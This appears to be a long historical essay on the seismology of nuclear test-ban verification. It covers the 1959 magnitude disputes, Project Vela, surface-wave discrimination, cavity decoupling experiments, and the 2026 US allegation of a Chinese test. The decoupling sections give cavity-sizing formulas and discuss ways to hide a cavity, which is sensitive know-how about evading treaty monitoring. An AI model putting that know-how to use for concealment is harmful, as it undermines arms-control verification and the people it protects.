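American seismologists used data from 17 stations to give Blanca a magnitude of 4.8 and Logan 4.4. In doing so, they found that the earlier magnitude for Rainier was too high. The seven nearby stations that had recorded Rainier turned out to give unusually high readings, and the analysts had left out of the average three others at similar distances that had not recorded it. Averaging only the stations that record an event tends to overestimate its magnitude. The seismologists lowered Rainier's magnitude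 from 4.25 to 4.06.

Even a change of 0.19 matters, because earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. A drop of 0.19 therefore raises the number of earthquakes by about half. After revising the whole relation between yield and magnitude, the American government estimated that about twice as many earthquakes matched an explosion of a given yield as the experts had thought.

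The new shots also produced weaker first motions than expected. The Americans concluded that the first swing had to be three times as large as the noise, so the same network could identify fewer earthquakes. This multiplied the effect of having more earthquakes to identify. In an invented example, a network identifies 90 of 100 earthquakes and leaves 10 unidentified. If the number of earthquakes doubles and the network can identify only half of them, it leaves 100 unidentified, ten times as many. The official estimates grew by a similar factor.

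On 5 January 1959 James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that the network meant to identify 90 percent of events at 5 kt would do so only at about 20 kt. Keeping the 5 kt threshold would take many more posts. Later that month Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist who had led the analysis, told a Senate subcommittee that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions. Richards and Zavales give Romney's figure for the Soviet Union and China as 100 to 500, while Jacobson and Stein give 100 to 600.

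The White House had meanwhile asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner, president of the research consortium Associated Universities, whether the lost ability to tell explosions from earthquakes could be recovered. In March 1959 the panel sent President Eisenhower a worldwide estimate within Romney's range, and a lower one that assumed the same posts had the best equipment then available. The government released both estimates in June. The panel stressed that they were tentative.

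| Unidentified continental earthquakes per year, worldwide | 5 kt and above | 10 kt and above | 20 kt and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | not given | not given |
| Same network, after Hardtack II | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Same network with improved equipment | 300 | 40 | 15 |

### The Soviet objections and the 1959 working group

Tsarapkin refused for most of 1959 to discuss the new data, saying that either side could produce endless new findings and that the treaty needed a fixed technical basis. Two scientists who had advised the Soviet delegation in 1958, one of them the seismologist Yuri Riznichenko, responded to the data itself in *Pravda* on 20 January. They wrote that the cavity made by Blanca had burst open and released some of the explosion's energy. They were mistaken, because the ground collapsed several seconds after the seismic waves left.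 They also pointed out that the Americans had ignored most of the seismic stations in the United States and all of those abroad. The Americans did not yet have the records from those stations in January, and they waited almost a year for the Soviet ones.

Their best argument was that the correction to Rainier was within the measurement error of 0.4 magnitude either way. Correcting a known mistake is worthwhile even when the correction is small, but this one was a weak basis for estimating how many earthquakes would look like explosions, because the count of earthquakes was so poor. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who advised the American government, told Congress in April 1960 that good figures for small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. The uncertainty in applying them to the Soviet Union was considerably larger than the change from Hardtack, and he thought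 Americans had probably made too much of the revised magnitudes. He and his colleagues were more worried about the weaker first motions.

In November 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to a meeting of scientists, Technical Working Group II, which sat in Geneva until 18 December. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* follows the argument through the verbatim records. Much of the argument was about a seismograph designed by Hugo Benioff of the California Institute of Technology, which the Americans had used for the Hardtack tests. The Soviet delegates said that it did not match the 1958 specification, so its readings were irrelevant to the Geneva network. In the second week the two sides discovered that the Russian and English texts of the specification differed. The Americans had an instrument built to the Soviet reading of the specification and set it up in Oklahoma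 next to one like those used for Hardtack. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the new instrument showed the first motion much less clearly. One earthquake is a limited test, but the Soviet delegates had no comparable evidence, and they did not change their position.

Their objection about the seismic shadow zone was more serious. In this belt, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from a source, P-waves fade, so a station records a weak signal even if the explosion was large. Unless the magnitude formula corrects for this exactly, such stations lower the average. Riznichenko excluded every reading from between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres, and Blanca's magnitude rose from 4.8 to 5.1. But he also excluded two stations in southern California, Woody and Barrett, because their readings were so much lower than the others. This is harder to defend, since removing low values will raise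 any average. Romney and the mathematician John Tukey insisted on using all the data.

The two delegations then drew different lines through the results, where M is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀Y

For a 1 kt explosion the logarithm is zero, so the American line gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet line 4.2. The experts of 1958 had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1 kt explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000, while the Soviet delegates estimated 7,400 and then, in their final report, 3,000. The relation that seismologists later established for Nevada gives 3.92 for 1 kt, almost exactly halfway between the two lines. For Blanca it gives 4.96, which is also almost exactly halfway between them. These comparisons are rough, because methods of measuring magnitude have changed, but they suggest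 that both delegations were wrong by about the same amount.

The working group also failed to agree on rules for deciding which events were earthquakes. The Americans objected that the Soviet rules would have classified both the Logan and Blanca explosions as earthquakes, while the Soviet delegates said the American rules would leave most recorded events under suspicion. The two sides agreed on a list of improvements to instruments but stated their other conclusions in separate annexes.

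Every scientist at the meeting took his own country's side on the technical questions, including Hans Bethe, who wanted a test ban. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists were insincere or that the Americans had orders to disagree. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet delegates' behaviour that they could not accept any finding that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. Fisk told the conference that the Americans had tried to be "as careful and as conservative as we could". There were so few explosions to study that a cautious scientist and a hopeful one could defend different readings of the same records.

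### The Berkner Panel and Project Vela

The Berkner Panel thought that better equipment could restore much of the capability the Geneva network seemed to have lost. Its simplest proposal was to increase the number of seismometers at each post from 10 to 100. Adding the records of many instruments together strengthens the signal, while noise that differs from one instrument to the next partly cancels. If the noise is fully independent, ten times as many instruments improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about three, the square root of ten. The panel also proposed unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, which it expected to identify 98 percent of events at 1 kt. It recommended putting seismometers in deep boreholes and looking for signs other than first motion. It briefly considered whether a large cavity could muffle a test.

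The panel's more lasting contribution was a research budget. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support. The panel asked for about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. In September 1959 the Department of Defense gave the work to its Advanced Research Projects Agency, under the name Project Vela. Vela Uniform dealt with underground tests, and the project's other two parts dealt with tests in space. Congress appropriated about $51 million for the first two years. According to Barth, government funding for seismological research rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s.

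Progress was slow at first. Universities did much of the work and took time to sign contracts, and the testing moratorium prevented anyone from firing a nuclear shot to check a theory. This changed after the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. By the middle of 1962 the United States had carried out 43 new underground tests, which gave seismologists many more to study than the three they had argued about before.

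They also had better instruments to record them. Under Vela, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey offered modern, identical seismographs to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, in return for copies of their records. This became the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network. For the first time, seismologists could compare records from many countries without arguing about whose instrument was at fault. The United States also planned seven stations of the Geneva type on its own territory. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, opened in October 1960 and could detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 3,000 kilometres away, well beyond the shadow zone. American scientists thought magnitude 4 corresponded to an explosion of about 1 kt, but they did not expect to identify events reliably unless the yield was close to 5 kt.

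Distant stations soon detected several foreign tests. Six stations of the new network and one in Sweden recorded the first Soviet underground explosion, of magnitude about 4.8, on 11 October 1961. The Atomic Energy Commission announced a second Soviet explosion, of 40 to 50 kt, on the day it took place in February 1962. After France exploded a device of 30 to 50 kt under the Sahara that May, 65 countries reported the signal to the Coast and Geodetic Survey within six weeks. Only the first test helps much in judging whether a country could have cheated without being caught, because the other two were large and the 1962 Soviet test took place near a known proving ground in a region with few earthquakes.

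The most consequential result came from counting earthquakes. American scientists had extrapolated from records made in 1932 and 1936 to estimate that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4.0. In 1962, with newer and much fuller records, they cut these figures to about 40 and 170. Of the 40 or so above magnitude 4.75, they now expected only 10 to 15 a year to remain unidentified. This number was lower because there were fewer earthquakes than they had thought, not because they had found a new way to identify them.

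Vela also found that a seismometer in a deep borehole was five to ten times as sensitive as one on the surface, because it was further from wind and traffic. But an explosion in alluvium, the loose gravel and sand of a desert basin, gave a signal only one-seventh as large as the same explosion in tuff, the compacted volcanic ash of the Nevada shots, and one-fourteenth as large as in granite. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that the system then under consideration would detect most tests down to 1 kt in granite and 2 to 6 kt in tuff, but only down to 20 kt in alluvium. A tester who chose alluvium would still risk exposure, because the ground above the explosion was likely to cave in and leave a visible hole.

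### The Gnome shot

On 10 December 1961, as part of a programme on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, the United States fired a nuclear device called Gnome about 350 metres down in a salt formation in New Mexico. Richards and Zavales put the yield at 3 kt, and Jacobson and Stein at 5 kt. Chemical explosions had led scientists to expect that a tamped shot in salt would produce a signal about two and a half times weaker than one in tuff. But Gnome's signal was considerably stronger than Logan's, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it. This gave the Americans their first clear sign that explosions of the same yield could produce very different magnitudes in different places.

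Supporters of a test ban welcomed the strong signal from Gnome, but the attempt to locate the shot went badly. Analysts locate a source by trying different positions and depths until the predicted arrival times match those the stations recorded. The predictions depend on how fast the waves travel, and Gnome showed that this speed varied across the Earth's crust more than the standard tables allowed for. When waves reach some stations earlier than predicted, analysts can match the recorded times only by moving the estimated source.

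In Gnome's case it moved the estimated source so far that the real site fell outside the area inspectors could have searched under the rules then being discussed. It also put the explosion about 130 kilometres deep, so anyone who had not known about the shot in advance would have concluded that it was an earthquake. This is worse than leaving an event unidentified, because a government would have a reason to ask about an unidentified event but would ignore one that its own analysts had cleared.

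Seismologists can correct for local wave speeds once they have measured them, most easily by recording an explosion whose time and place they already know. After Gnome, they could do this for New Mexico. They had no such explosions for most of the Soviet Union, where the corrections mattered most. The result made officials in Washington a good deal less confident in seismology.

### What a given magnitude meant

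The Gnome shot also raised doubts about the conversion from magnitude to yield. American officials had taken the threshold in the 1960 draft treaty, magnitude 4.75, to mean a bomb of 19 or 20 kt. Richards and Zavales trace this to a relation that Romney was apparently using by 1960, a different line from the one the Americans had defended in Geneva:

m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀Y

Setting m to 4.75 gives log₁₀Y = 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275, or a yield of about 19 kt. The later relations give about 10 kt in Nevada and 2.5 kt at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test area in Kazakhstan. The difference comes partly from the rock around the explosion, which determines how much of the energy becomes seismic waves, and partly from the deeper rock along the waves' path, which weakens them more in some regions than others. A treaty limit based on magnitude would therefore have held Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk to much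 lower yields than American tests in Nevada.

An early hint of this came in March 1960, when the Soviet Union exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those of a 5 kt nuclear explosion under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter, the RAND physicist who had developed the theory of decoupling, said he did not accept the report because it lacked confirming details. Seismologists would now expect either explosion to have a magnitude of about 4.5, so the Soviet report was probably correct.

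The same error had inflated Romney's count of suspicious earthquakes. By his relation between yield and magnitude, a 5 kt explosion has a magnitude of about 4.4. At Semipalatinsk it would have been nearly 5.0, and only about a quarter as many earthquakes reach that size. Romney also believed that about 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide had a magnitude of 4 or more, but the modern figure is about 7,500. Correcting both figures reduces the number of earthquakes comparable to a 5 kt Soviet test by a factor of about ten, even without better methods for telling earthquakes from explosions. He was also too pessimistic about detection, expecting the Geneva network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5. Seismologists would now expect a less dense network to reach 3 or 3.5.

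All three errors made a test ban look harder to verify. Limited data could explain them without bias, because in 1959 the United States had no underground explosions outside Nevada to learn from, and the old Soviet earthquake records were the best available. The Soviet estimates were not consistently better. Together, the modern earthquake count and the later Nevada relation imply that about 9,000 earthquakes a year are larger than a 1 kt explosion in Nevada. That is close to the 10,000 that the experts had agreed on in 1958, before either side revised the figure.

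### Surface waves

First motion never became a reliable way to identify explosions. On many records the P-wave grows gradually out of the noise, so an analyst cannot tell whether the ground moved up or down first. Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who had studied quarry blasts, suggested looking for what he called the "lonesome P", a strong P-wave without the S-wave that normally follows it in an earthquake. This method also failed, because many nuclear explosions did produce S-waves.

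The method that worked compares the size of an event's surface waves with the size of its P-waves. An explosion acts very briefly on a small volume of rock and mostly pushes outward. An earthquake with equally strong P-waves involves a larger area of rock, takes longer, and shears the rock sideways, so it produces much larger long, slow surface waves. Seismologists therefore calculate two magnitudes for each event, mb from the P-waves (b for "body", because they travel through the body of the Earth) and Ms from the surface waves. If two events have the same mb but one has a much lower Ms, that one is probably the explosion.

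James Brune and his colleagues at Columbia University's Lamont Observatory published an early version of this result in June 1963. They compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions in California and Nevada. When the faster waves were the same size, most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion. Lamont researchers later applied the idea to signals from great distances. An American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of only 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Robert Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy then used the method on two events in southern Algeria and correctly identified both as explosions.

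By 1971 seismologists had enough records from Nevada to compare earthquakes and explosions on a plot. The lines for the two groups lay 0.8 of a magnitude apart, so earthquakes had surface waves about six times as large at the same mb (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3). The groups stayed apart below mb 4. The main weakness of first motion is that it depends on a single small swing at the start, and this comparison avoids that by using the full size of the waves. It also works from stations thousands of kilometres away. However, the surface waves must be large enough to measure, and those from a small explosion are very weak.

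This research came too late for the test-ban talks. Brune's paper appeared about six weeks before the negotiators met in Moscow, and it covered only one region and fairly short distances. The work on distant explosions followed in 1966 and 1967, and the Nevada comparison of 1971 was not released for several more years. Fedorov was right in 1958 that the records contained more than first motion, but neither he nor anyone else could then say what to measure.

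Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a comprehensive ban to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network. With the standard seismographs, they could identify about 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea. They classified the rest by comparing Ms with mb. Coverage of Europe and Asia was still thin, and a treaty would have needed more stations there. But by the early 1970s the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that seismologists could not tell from a 5 kt explosion was about zero a year. Romney had predicted 100 to 500. The near-zero figure applies to tamped explosions, not to a bomb set off in a large cavity.

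## Whether a large cavity could hide a nuclear test

In March 1959 Albert Latter and three colleagues at RAND concluded that a bomb exploded in a very large underground cavity could produce a seismic signal about 300 times weaker than one packed tightly in rock. Distant stations might then miss the test, in which case nobody would ask for an inspection.

This method is called decoupling, and the decoupling factor is the signal from a tamped explosion divided by the signal from a decoupled explosion of the same yield. Before the theory was developed, Brown and Bethe suggested in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, their 1958 appendix for the Bethe Panel, that a tester might cut the seismic energy tenfold by first digging a large chamber, perhaps in a salt dome (a huge underground bulge of rock salt). They thought this could make a 5 kt explosion look like half a kiloton,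 but doubted that anyone could dig a cave large enough to do the same for 50 kt. They had no way to calculate how big the chamber had to be.

### How a cavity weakens the signal

A tamped bomb pushes the surrounding rock permanently outward. At Rainier, rock 110 metres from the bomb moved by about 15 centimetres. In Latter's theory, this permanent expansion determines the strength of the slow waves that reach distant stations. In a cavity, the explosion first heats a large volume of gas, and the pressure on the walls is much lower. If the pressure is low enough, the rock responds elastically, moving slightly and then returning to its original position without cracking or flowing.

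Mathews and McMillan, in *The Effect of Plasticity on Decoupling of Underground Explosions*, a RAND study, explain what can go wrong. Rock withstands squeezing far better than pulling, so gas pressure can stretch the cavity wall until it cracks. Rock can also flow like stiff putty if the stress exceeds its strength. The greatest strain comes when the bomb's shock wave bounces off the wall. To keep the rock elastic even then, the RAND physicists required the average gas pressure afterwards to stay below half of the overburden pressure, which is the pressure from the weight of rock above the cavity:

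(γ − 1)W/V ≤ ½ρgh

The left side is the gas pressure, where W is the energy of the explosion, V is the volume of the cavity, and γ is a number that depends on the gas. On the right, ρ is the density of the rock, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and h is the depth. The necessary volume therefore rises in proportion to the yield and falls in proportion to the depth. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, gives it as 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton in salt at a depth of about one kilometre, so in general

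V ≈ 70,000 × Y/h,

with V in cubic metres, the yield Y in kilotons and h in kilometres.

A 1 kt explosion a kilometre down needs a spherical cavity with a radius of about 26 metres. A 20 kt explosion at the same depth needs a radius of about 69 metres and a volume of 1.4 million cubic metres. At half that depth, the volume doubles and the radius grows to 87 metres. A deeper cavity could be smaller, but salt slowly flows under pressure, and air-filled cavities in it tend to close below roughly 900 to 1,300 metres. Latter wrote that construction engineers thought it feasible to build cavities for explosions as large as 100 kt.

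Making the cavity bigger than the rule requires does not weaken the signal further. Once all the surrounding rock stays elastic, the signal depends on the yield and not on the cavity's size, and even a perfect cavity leaves some signal.

### Magnitude and apparent yield

Magnitude is a logarithm of amplitude, so decoupling lowers an explosion's magnitude by the logarithm of the decoupling factor. By Romney's relation, a tamped 20 kt explosion has a magnitude of 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀20, or about 4.8. The table shows the magnitude of a 20 kt explosion at different decoupling factors, and the size of the tamped explosion that would produce the same signal.

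| Decoupling factor | Magnitude of a 20 kt explosion | Equivalent tamped yield, by Romney's relation | Equivalent tamped yield, if amplitude is proportional to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tamped) | 4.8 | 20 kt | 20 kt |
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.6 kt | 2 kt |
| 70 | 2.9 | 34 tons | 290 tons |
| 300 | 2.3 | 4 tons | 67 tons |

Romney expected the Geneva network to have a detection limit of magnitude 4 or 4.5. With that limit, muffling by a factor of ten would have been enough to hide a 20 kt test.

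The last two columns differ because apparent yield does not fall in proportion to signal amplitude. Under Romney's relation, a tenfold cut in amplitude lowers the apparent yield by a factor of about 32, and a 4.6-fold cut is enough to lower it tenfold. Nobody had data to support his relation for explosions of a few tons, so the magnitudes are more reliable than either column of yields.

The Berkner Panel's conclusion is easy to misread for this reason. Richards and Zavales write that the panel expected a cavity to reduce apparent yield about tenfold, and that this was less pessimistic than Latter's estimate. The panel's report, which accompanies Berkner's *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, instead gives a reduction in "the seismic signal by a factor of ten or more", with much larger reductions possible in principle. Its theoretical estimate for hard rock was a factor of about 700, higher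 than Latter's 300. Latter and Bethe both signed the report.

The panel treated the two quantities as interchangeable. It multiplied the network's 5 kt threshold by 700 and concluded that a cavity could in theory conceal a 3.5-megaton explosion, though it thought the size and cost of the hole would make this very difficult. That calculation works only if amplitude grows in proportion to yield, as on the line the Americans defended in Geneva later that year. On Romney's later line, weakening the signal tenfold would hide a far larger explosion than proportional growth implies.

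The factor of ten had some support from real explosions. The Hardtack II shot Evans had produced a signal ten times weaker than Tamalpais, another shot in the series with about the same yield, although nobody had tried to muffle Evans. The factor of 700 came only from a calculation. The panel did not know how much pressure rock could take before it stopped behaving elastically, or how often rock contained cracks. The panel was also puzzled that its theory predicted a ground shock 30 times weaker than the one produced by bombs exploding in the open air. It asked for chemical explosions, followed by nuclear ones.

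### The Soviet response in Geneva

Bethe later recalled that the Soviet delegates "seemed stunned" when he and Latter presented the theory to Technical Working Group II. According to Richards and Zavales, the theory outraged the Soviet side, which asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend time and money on ways to get around it.

The scientific discussion went better than the one about magnitudes. After several meetings the Soviet delegates accepted the theory as valid, but argued that nobody had shown it could work in practice. This was reasonable in 1959. The British delegation described a few small TNT explosions in cavities that summer, which seemed to support Latter, but no one had tried anything close to a kiloton. The group could not think of any countermeasure to recommend.

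### Project Cowboy

By March 1960 the United States had completed Project Cowboy, a series of chemical explosions in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. The experimenters used two spherical cavities, 12 and 30 feet across (3.7 and 9.1 metres), about 240 metres underground. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities*, a journal report on the project, explains that the experimenters paired shots in the cavities with tamped ones and measured both at distances of up to 100 kilometres. Latter describes charges weighing between 20 and 2,000 pounds.

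The tamped shots produced signals about 120 times larger than those from equal charges in a big enough cavity. This confirmed the principle, but Latter kept his estimate of a 300-fold reduction because it compared a cavity in salt with a tamped explosion in Nevada tuff, and he supposed that a tamped explosion sends out waves two or three times weaker in salt than in tuff. The strong signal from the Gnome shot later undercut this explanation.

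Latter was more surprised that a cavity too small for the charge still greatly weakened the signal. A 1,000-pound charge in the 12-foot sphere exceeded the elastic limit by a factor of about 15, yet its signal was 30 times weaker than that of a tamped charge. The cavity suffered so little damage that the experimenters used it again for 2,000 pounds, and the factor of 30 fell only by about half. Latter concluded that a state could explode 20 kt in a cavity meant for 1 or 2 kt without the Geneva network detecting it. He noted that cavities of that size already existed. This was more serious for the treaty than the factor of 300, because a cheater would no longer need years of digging or an enormous hole.

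But Latter was extrapolating from less than a ton of explosive to 20,000 tons. Mathews and McMillan also pointed out that the mine was shallow, so the pressure in even the most overloaded Cowboy shot barely exceeded the elastic limit of the salt. At a depth of a kilometre, the same overloading would produce about 1,000 atmospheres, enough to make the salt flow. They still expected a decoupling factor at least as good as Cowboy's, but they wanted better measurements of how salt behaves under such loads.

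### Salmon, Sterling and Azgir

The only good nuclear test of the theory took place in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964 the United States fired Salmon, a tamped explosion of 5.3 kt, which left a cavity about 17 metres in radius. In 1966 it exploded Sterling, a 0.38 kt device, inside that cavity. The National Research Council's 2012 review, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, gives the decoupling factor as 72, with an uncertainty of 8. Calculations made shortly before the shot had predicted about 125.

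Sterling was almost fully decoupled even though its yield was 1.8 times what Latter's rule allowed for the cavity, so the rule was cautious. A later study by the seismologists Denny and Goodman concluded that a larger cavity would not have raised the decoupling factor much above 70. The National Research Council's seismologists reject a claim people have since drawn from this number, that a 70 kt test could look like a 1 kt test and escape detection. They say that nobody could fully decouple 70 kt, and that today's monitoring network would detect 1 kt anyway.

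The Soviet Union provided the only evidence from a larger explosion. In 1971 it set off a 64 kt explosion in a salt dome at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, which left a cavity about 74 metres across at a depth of nearly a kilometre. In 1976 it set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kt inside that cavity. By Latter's rule, the cavity was large enough to fully muffle only about 3 kt.

Many stations in Europe and Asia, and some as far away as Canada, recorded the 1976 explosion, which had a magnitude of 4.06. News reports at the time said it was quickly recognised as a decoupled nuclear test. The National Research Council puts the decoupling factor at 12 to 15, while computer models adjusted to fit Sterling had given 50 to 65.

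The Azgir result is hard to reconcile with Latter's claim about small cavities. In Cowboy, a charge 15 times too large for its cavity produced a signal 30 times weaker, but at Azgir a bomb about three times too large achieved only half that reduction. The factor for Azgir depends on how the 1971 explosion is scaled down. The published range is consistent with an amplitude proportional to yield, while the gentler slope that seismologists later found at Semipalatinsk would give 20 to 25. Neither is close to 70. A single explosion also cannot show how other salt domes would behave.

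#### Why nearby stations help

Sterling's factor of 70 applies to low-frequency waves. A decoupled explosion loses much less of its high-frequency signal, because it disturbs a smaller region of rock and produces faster vibrations. For a fully decoupled 10 kt explosion, the calculated factor falls from about 70 at low frequencies to 15 at 10 vibrations a second. For a 1 kt explosion, it falls to 30 at 15 vibrations a second and to 10 at 25 vibrations a second.

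Rapid vibrations die out over long distances, so this was little help to the Geneva network, which had to rely on signals from more than 2,000 kilometres away. The Berkner Panel noticed the effect in 1959 and calculated that closely spaced unmanned stations would cut its theoretical factor for a 1 kt signal from 700 to 350.

In most of Russia and near the Chinese and Indian test sites, modern stations within a few hundred kilometres of an explosion can often record seismic waves at 20 vibrations a second. They may not need such high frequencies to detect a decoupled explosion there. If a cavity weakens the signal from a 1 kt explosion by a factor of 70, the signal is about as strong as that from a tamped explosion of 15 tons. The National Research Council reports that the international network can detect an explosion of that size at the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya.

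### Building and hiding the cavity

The Berkner Panel did not think cost would stop a superpower from building a large cavity. It assumed a lower safe pressure than Latter did, so its cavities needed about twice the volume per kiloton. On that basis, a 7 kt explosion required a cavity of a million cubic metres, which engineers could wash out of a salt dome in six months to a year for $4 million to $7 million. The panel's main concern was finding a dome with enough water nearby.

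This technique, called solution mining, uses about seven cubic metres of fresh water for every cubic metre of salt. Latter's 20 kt cavity would take about 10 million cubic metres of water, and the operator would have to dispose of the resulting brine. The operator might put it into a deep aquifer, but the pumps and tanks at existing sites are easy to see. The cavity would then have to be emptied, because an explosion in brine would be well coupled. Companies that store oil or gas in salt caverns rarely replace the contents with air, because the cavern may collapse without them, so the existing holes Latter had in mind were less convenient than they sounded.

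Soviet engineers also had trouble keeping cavities open. In the 1980s they set off 15 nuclear explosions in salt near Astrakhan to create storage space for the gas industry, and most of the cavities, perhaps all, closed within several years. Making a cavity with a bomb also requires a tamped explosion 14 to 20 times larger than the test to be hidden, and seismologists know where all the larger cavity-making explosions took place. The eight Soviet cavities large enough to decouple a one-kiloton test are in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, so Russia lost them when the Soviet Union broke up.

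Many of the places where a state would want to test also lack suitable salt. North Korea has no known deposits, and the Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites have no thick salt. Areas with thick salt usually have very few earthquakes, so even a small seismic event there would attract attention.

The alternative is hard rock, which is common but much harder and more expensive to excavate. The tester must also hide tens of thousands of cubic metres of rubble per kiloton. Chemical explosions in hard rock, none larger than about 10 tons, have produced decoupling factors of 20 to 40. The National Research Council's seismologists think a state anxious not to be caught would count on a factor of only 10 to 20 and keep its tests below half a kiloton.

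Hard rock is also full of joints and faults that can let radioactive gas escape, especially xenon, which does not react with anything on its way to the surface. A decoupled explosion does not melt the surrounding rock as a tamped one does, so the methods developed for containing ordinary underground explosions are of little use. Escaping gas is a particular danger for the cheater because it can show that an explosion was nuclear, which a faint seismic signal cannot.

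A state trying this for the first time would also have to get the bomb's yield right. Suppose it prepares a cavity like the one at Azgir for 3 kt, and the bomb produces 9 kt. The National Research Council's figures for that site imply a magnitude of about 4.1 instead of the expected 2.9. The explosion is three times larger than planned, but the signal is some 15 times stronger because the cavity is too small to muffle the larger explosion properly. A tester could allow for this with a much bigger cavity, but would then have to remove more salt or rock. It would also have no earlier tests of its own against which to check its calculations, and the American models had been wrong about both Sterling and Azgir.

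### How much the engineering limits prove

For these reasons the 2012 review concludes that tests of 1 to 10 kt decoupled by factors of 50 to 100 are "not credible" for the countries that most concern the United States. Turnbull and Leith, two of the specialists whose work it discusses, have argued that large cavities could conceal tests well above a kiloton. They point to the large caverns that industry has already built in salt, and Leith and others have suggested long, narrow chambers in hard rock, which are easier to dig than spheres. The reviewers answer that many existing caverns are too shallow to contain an explosion, and that a long chamber has more wall area for its volume and is more likely to meet a crack. Turnbull accepts that decoupling is impractical above 10 kt, so the disagreement is mainly about yields of 1 to 10 kt.

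Turnbull also claimed that the Soviet Union had tested evasively in mines, on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and in Ukraine in 1979. The Kola explosion is a poor example of evasion, because at least 47 stations recorded it and its magnitude of 4.6 is normal for a tamped explosion of 2.1 kt.

The Ukrainian case supports the critics more than the reviewers allow. The explosion, of about a third of a kiloton in a coal mine, became publicly known when *The New York Times* reported it in 1992. A Norwegian seismic array had recorded it at magnitude 3.3. In an analysis published the following year, seismologists attributed the weak signal to soft rock rather than a cavity and thought that newer stations would have recorded it much better. Still, it is easier to find a signal after a newspaper has reported the date than to pick it out at the time.

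The National Academies had raised another way to use a mine in their previous review, in 2002. A state could set off its bomb during a large industrial blast and hope that analysts would attribute the signal to mining. But mining companies fire their explosives as a rapid sequence of small charges, which typically makes the signal 30 to 100 times weaker than a single charge would produce. Only a few mining regions regularly produce blasts that distant stations can detect.

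The arguments for and against decoupling both depend on very little data. The 2012 review could list only three nuclear explosions that had been significantly decoupled, and the degree of decoupling is unknown for one of them, a small American shot in 1985. The review called this surprising, because opponents of a test ban had cited the technique as a major obstacle for 50 years. American testers had seldom thought it important enough to pay for an experiment. The evidence is good enough to rule out the easy 20 kt test that Latter described in 1960, but we can conclude much less from it about an explosion of a few hundred tons.

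### The allegation against China in 2026

A current dispute concerns an explosion of roughly that size. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes him as saying that China had used decoupling "to hide its activities from the world". He also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but did not give a yield for the one in 2020.

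Later that month, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the magnitude as 2.75, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, reports that the evidence came from the Makanchi seismic station in Kazakhstan. Makanchi belongs to the international monitoring network set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the United States and China have signed but which is not yet in force.

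On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO, which runs the network, said that its stations had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). It said the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. On 17 February, the CTBTO said the stations had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and it could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone.

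The two statements are compatible, because the network had detected the events but could not identify them. The published coordinates put the events nearly 60 kilometres apart, although locations for such weak signals are likely to be rough. The treaty provides for on-site inspections and other ways to resolve such a case, but only once it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications.

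China denies the charge. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the CTBTO's first statement in his rebuttal, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published. China has also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume testing, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese research institute JIIA. President Trump had threatened in October 2025 to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

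The American account is physically possible. If the relation between magnitude and yield at Semipalatinsk also held at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, and for such small explosions, a tamped shot of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of about 5 tons. If a cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of 10 to 20, as a cautious tester might expect in hard rock, the yield would be roughly 120 to 290 tons. But the same calculation would give a yield of a few hundred tons for any small earthquake near the site. A decoupled explosion looks like a smaller event, so the magnitude alone cannot show that anyone used a cavity.

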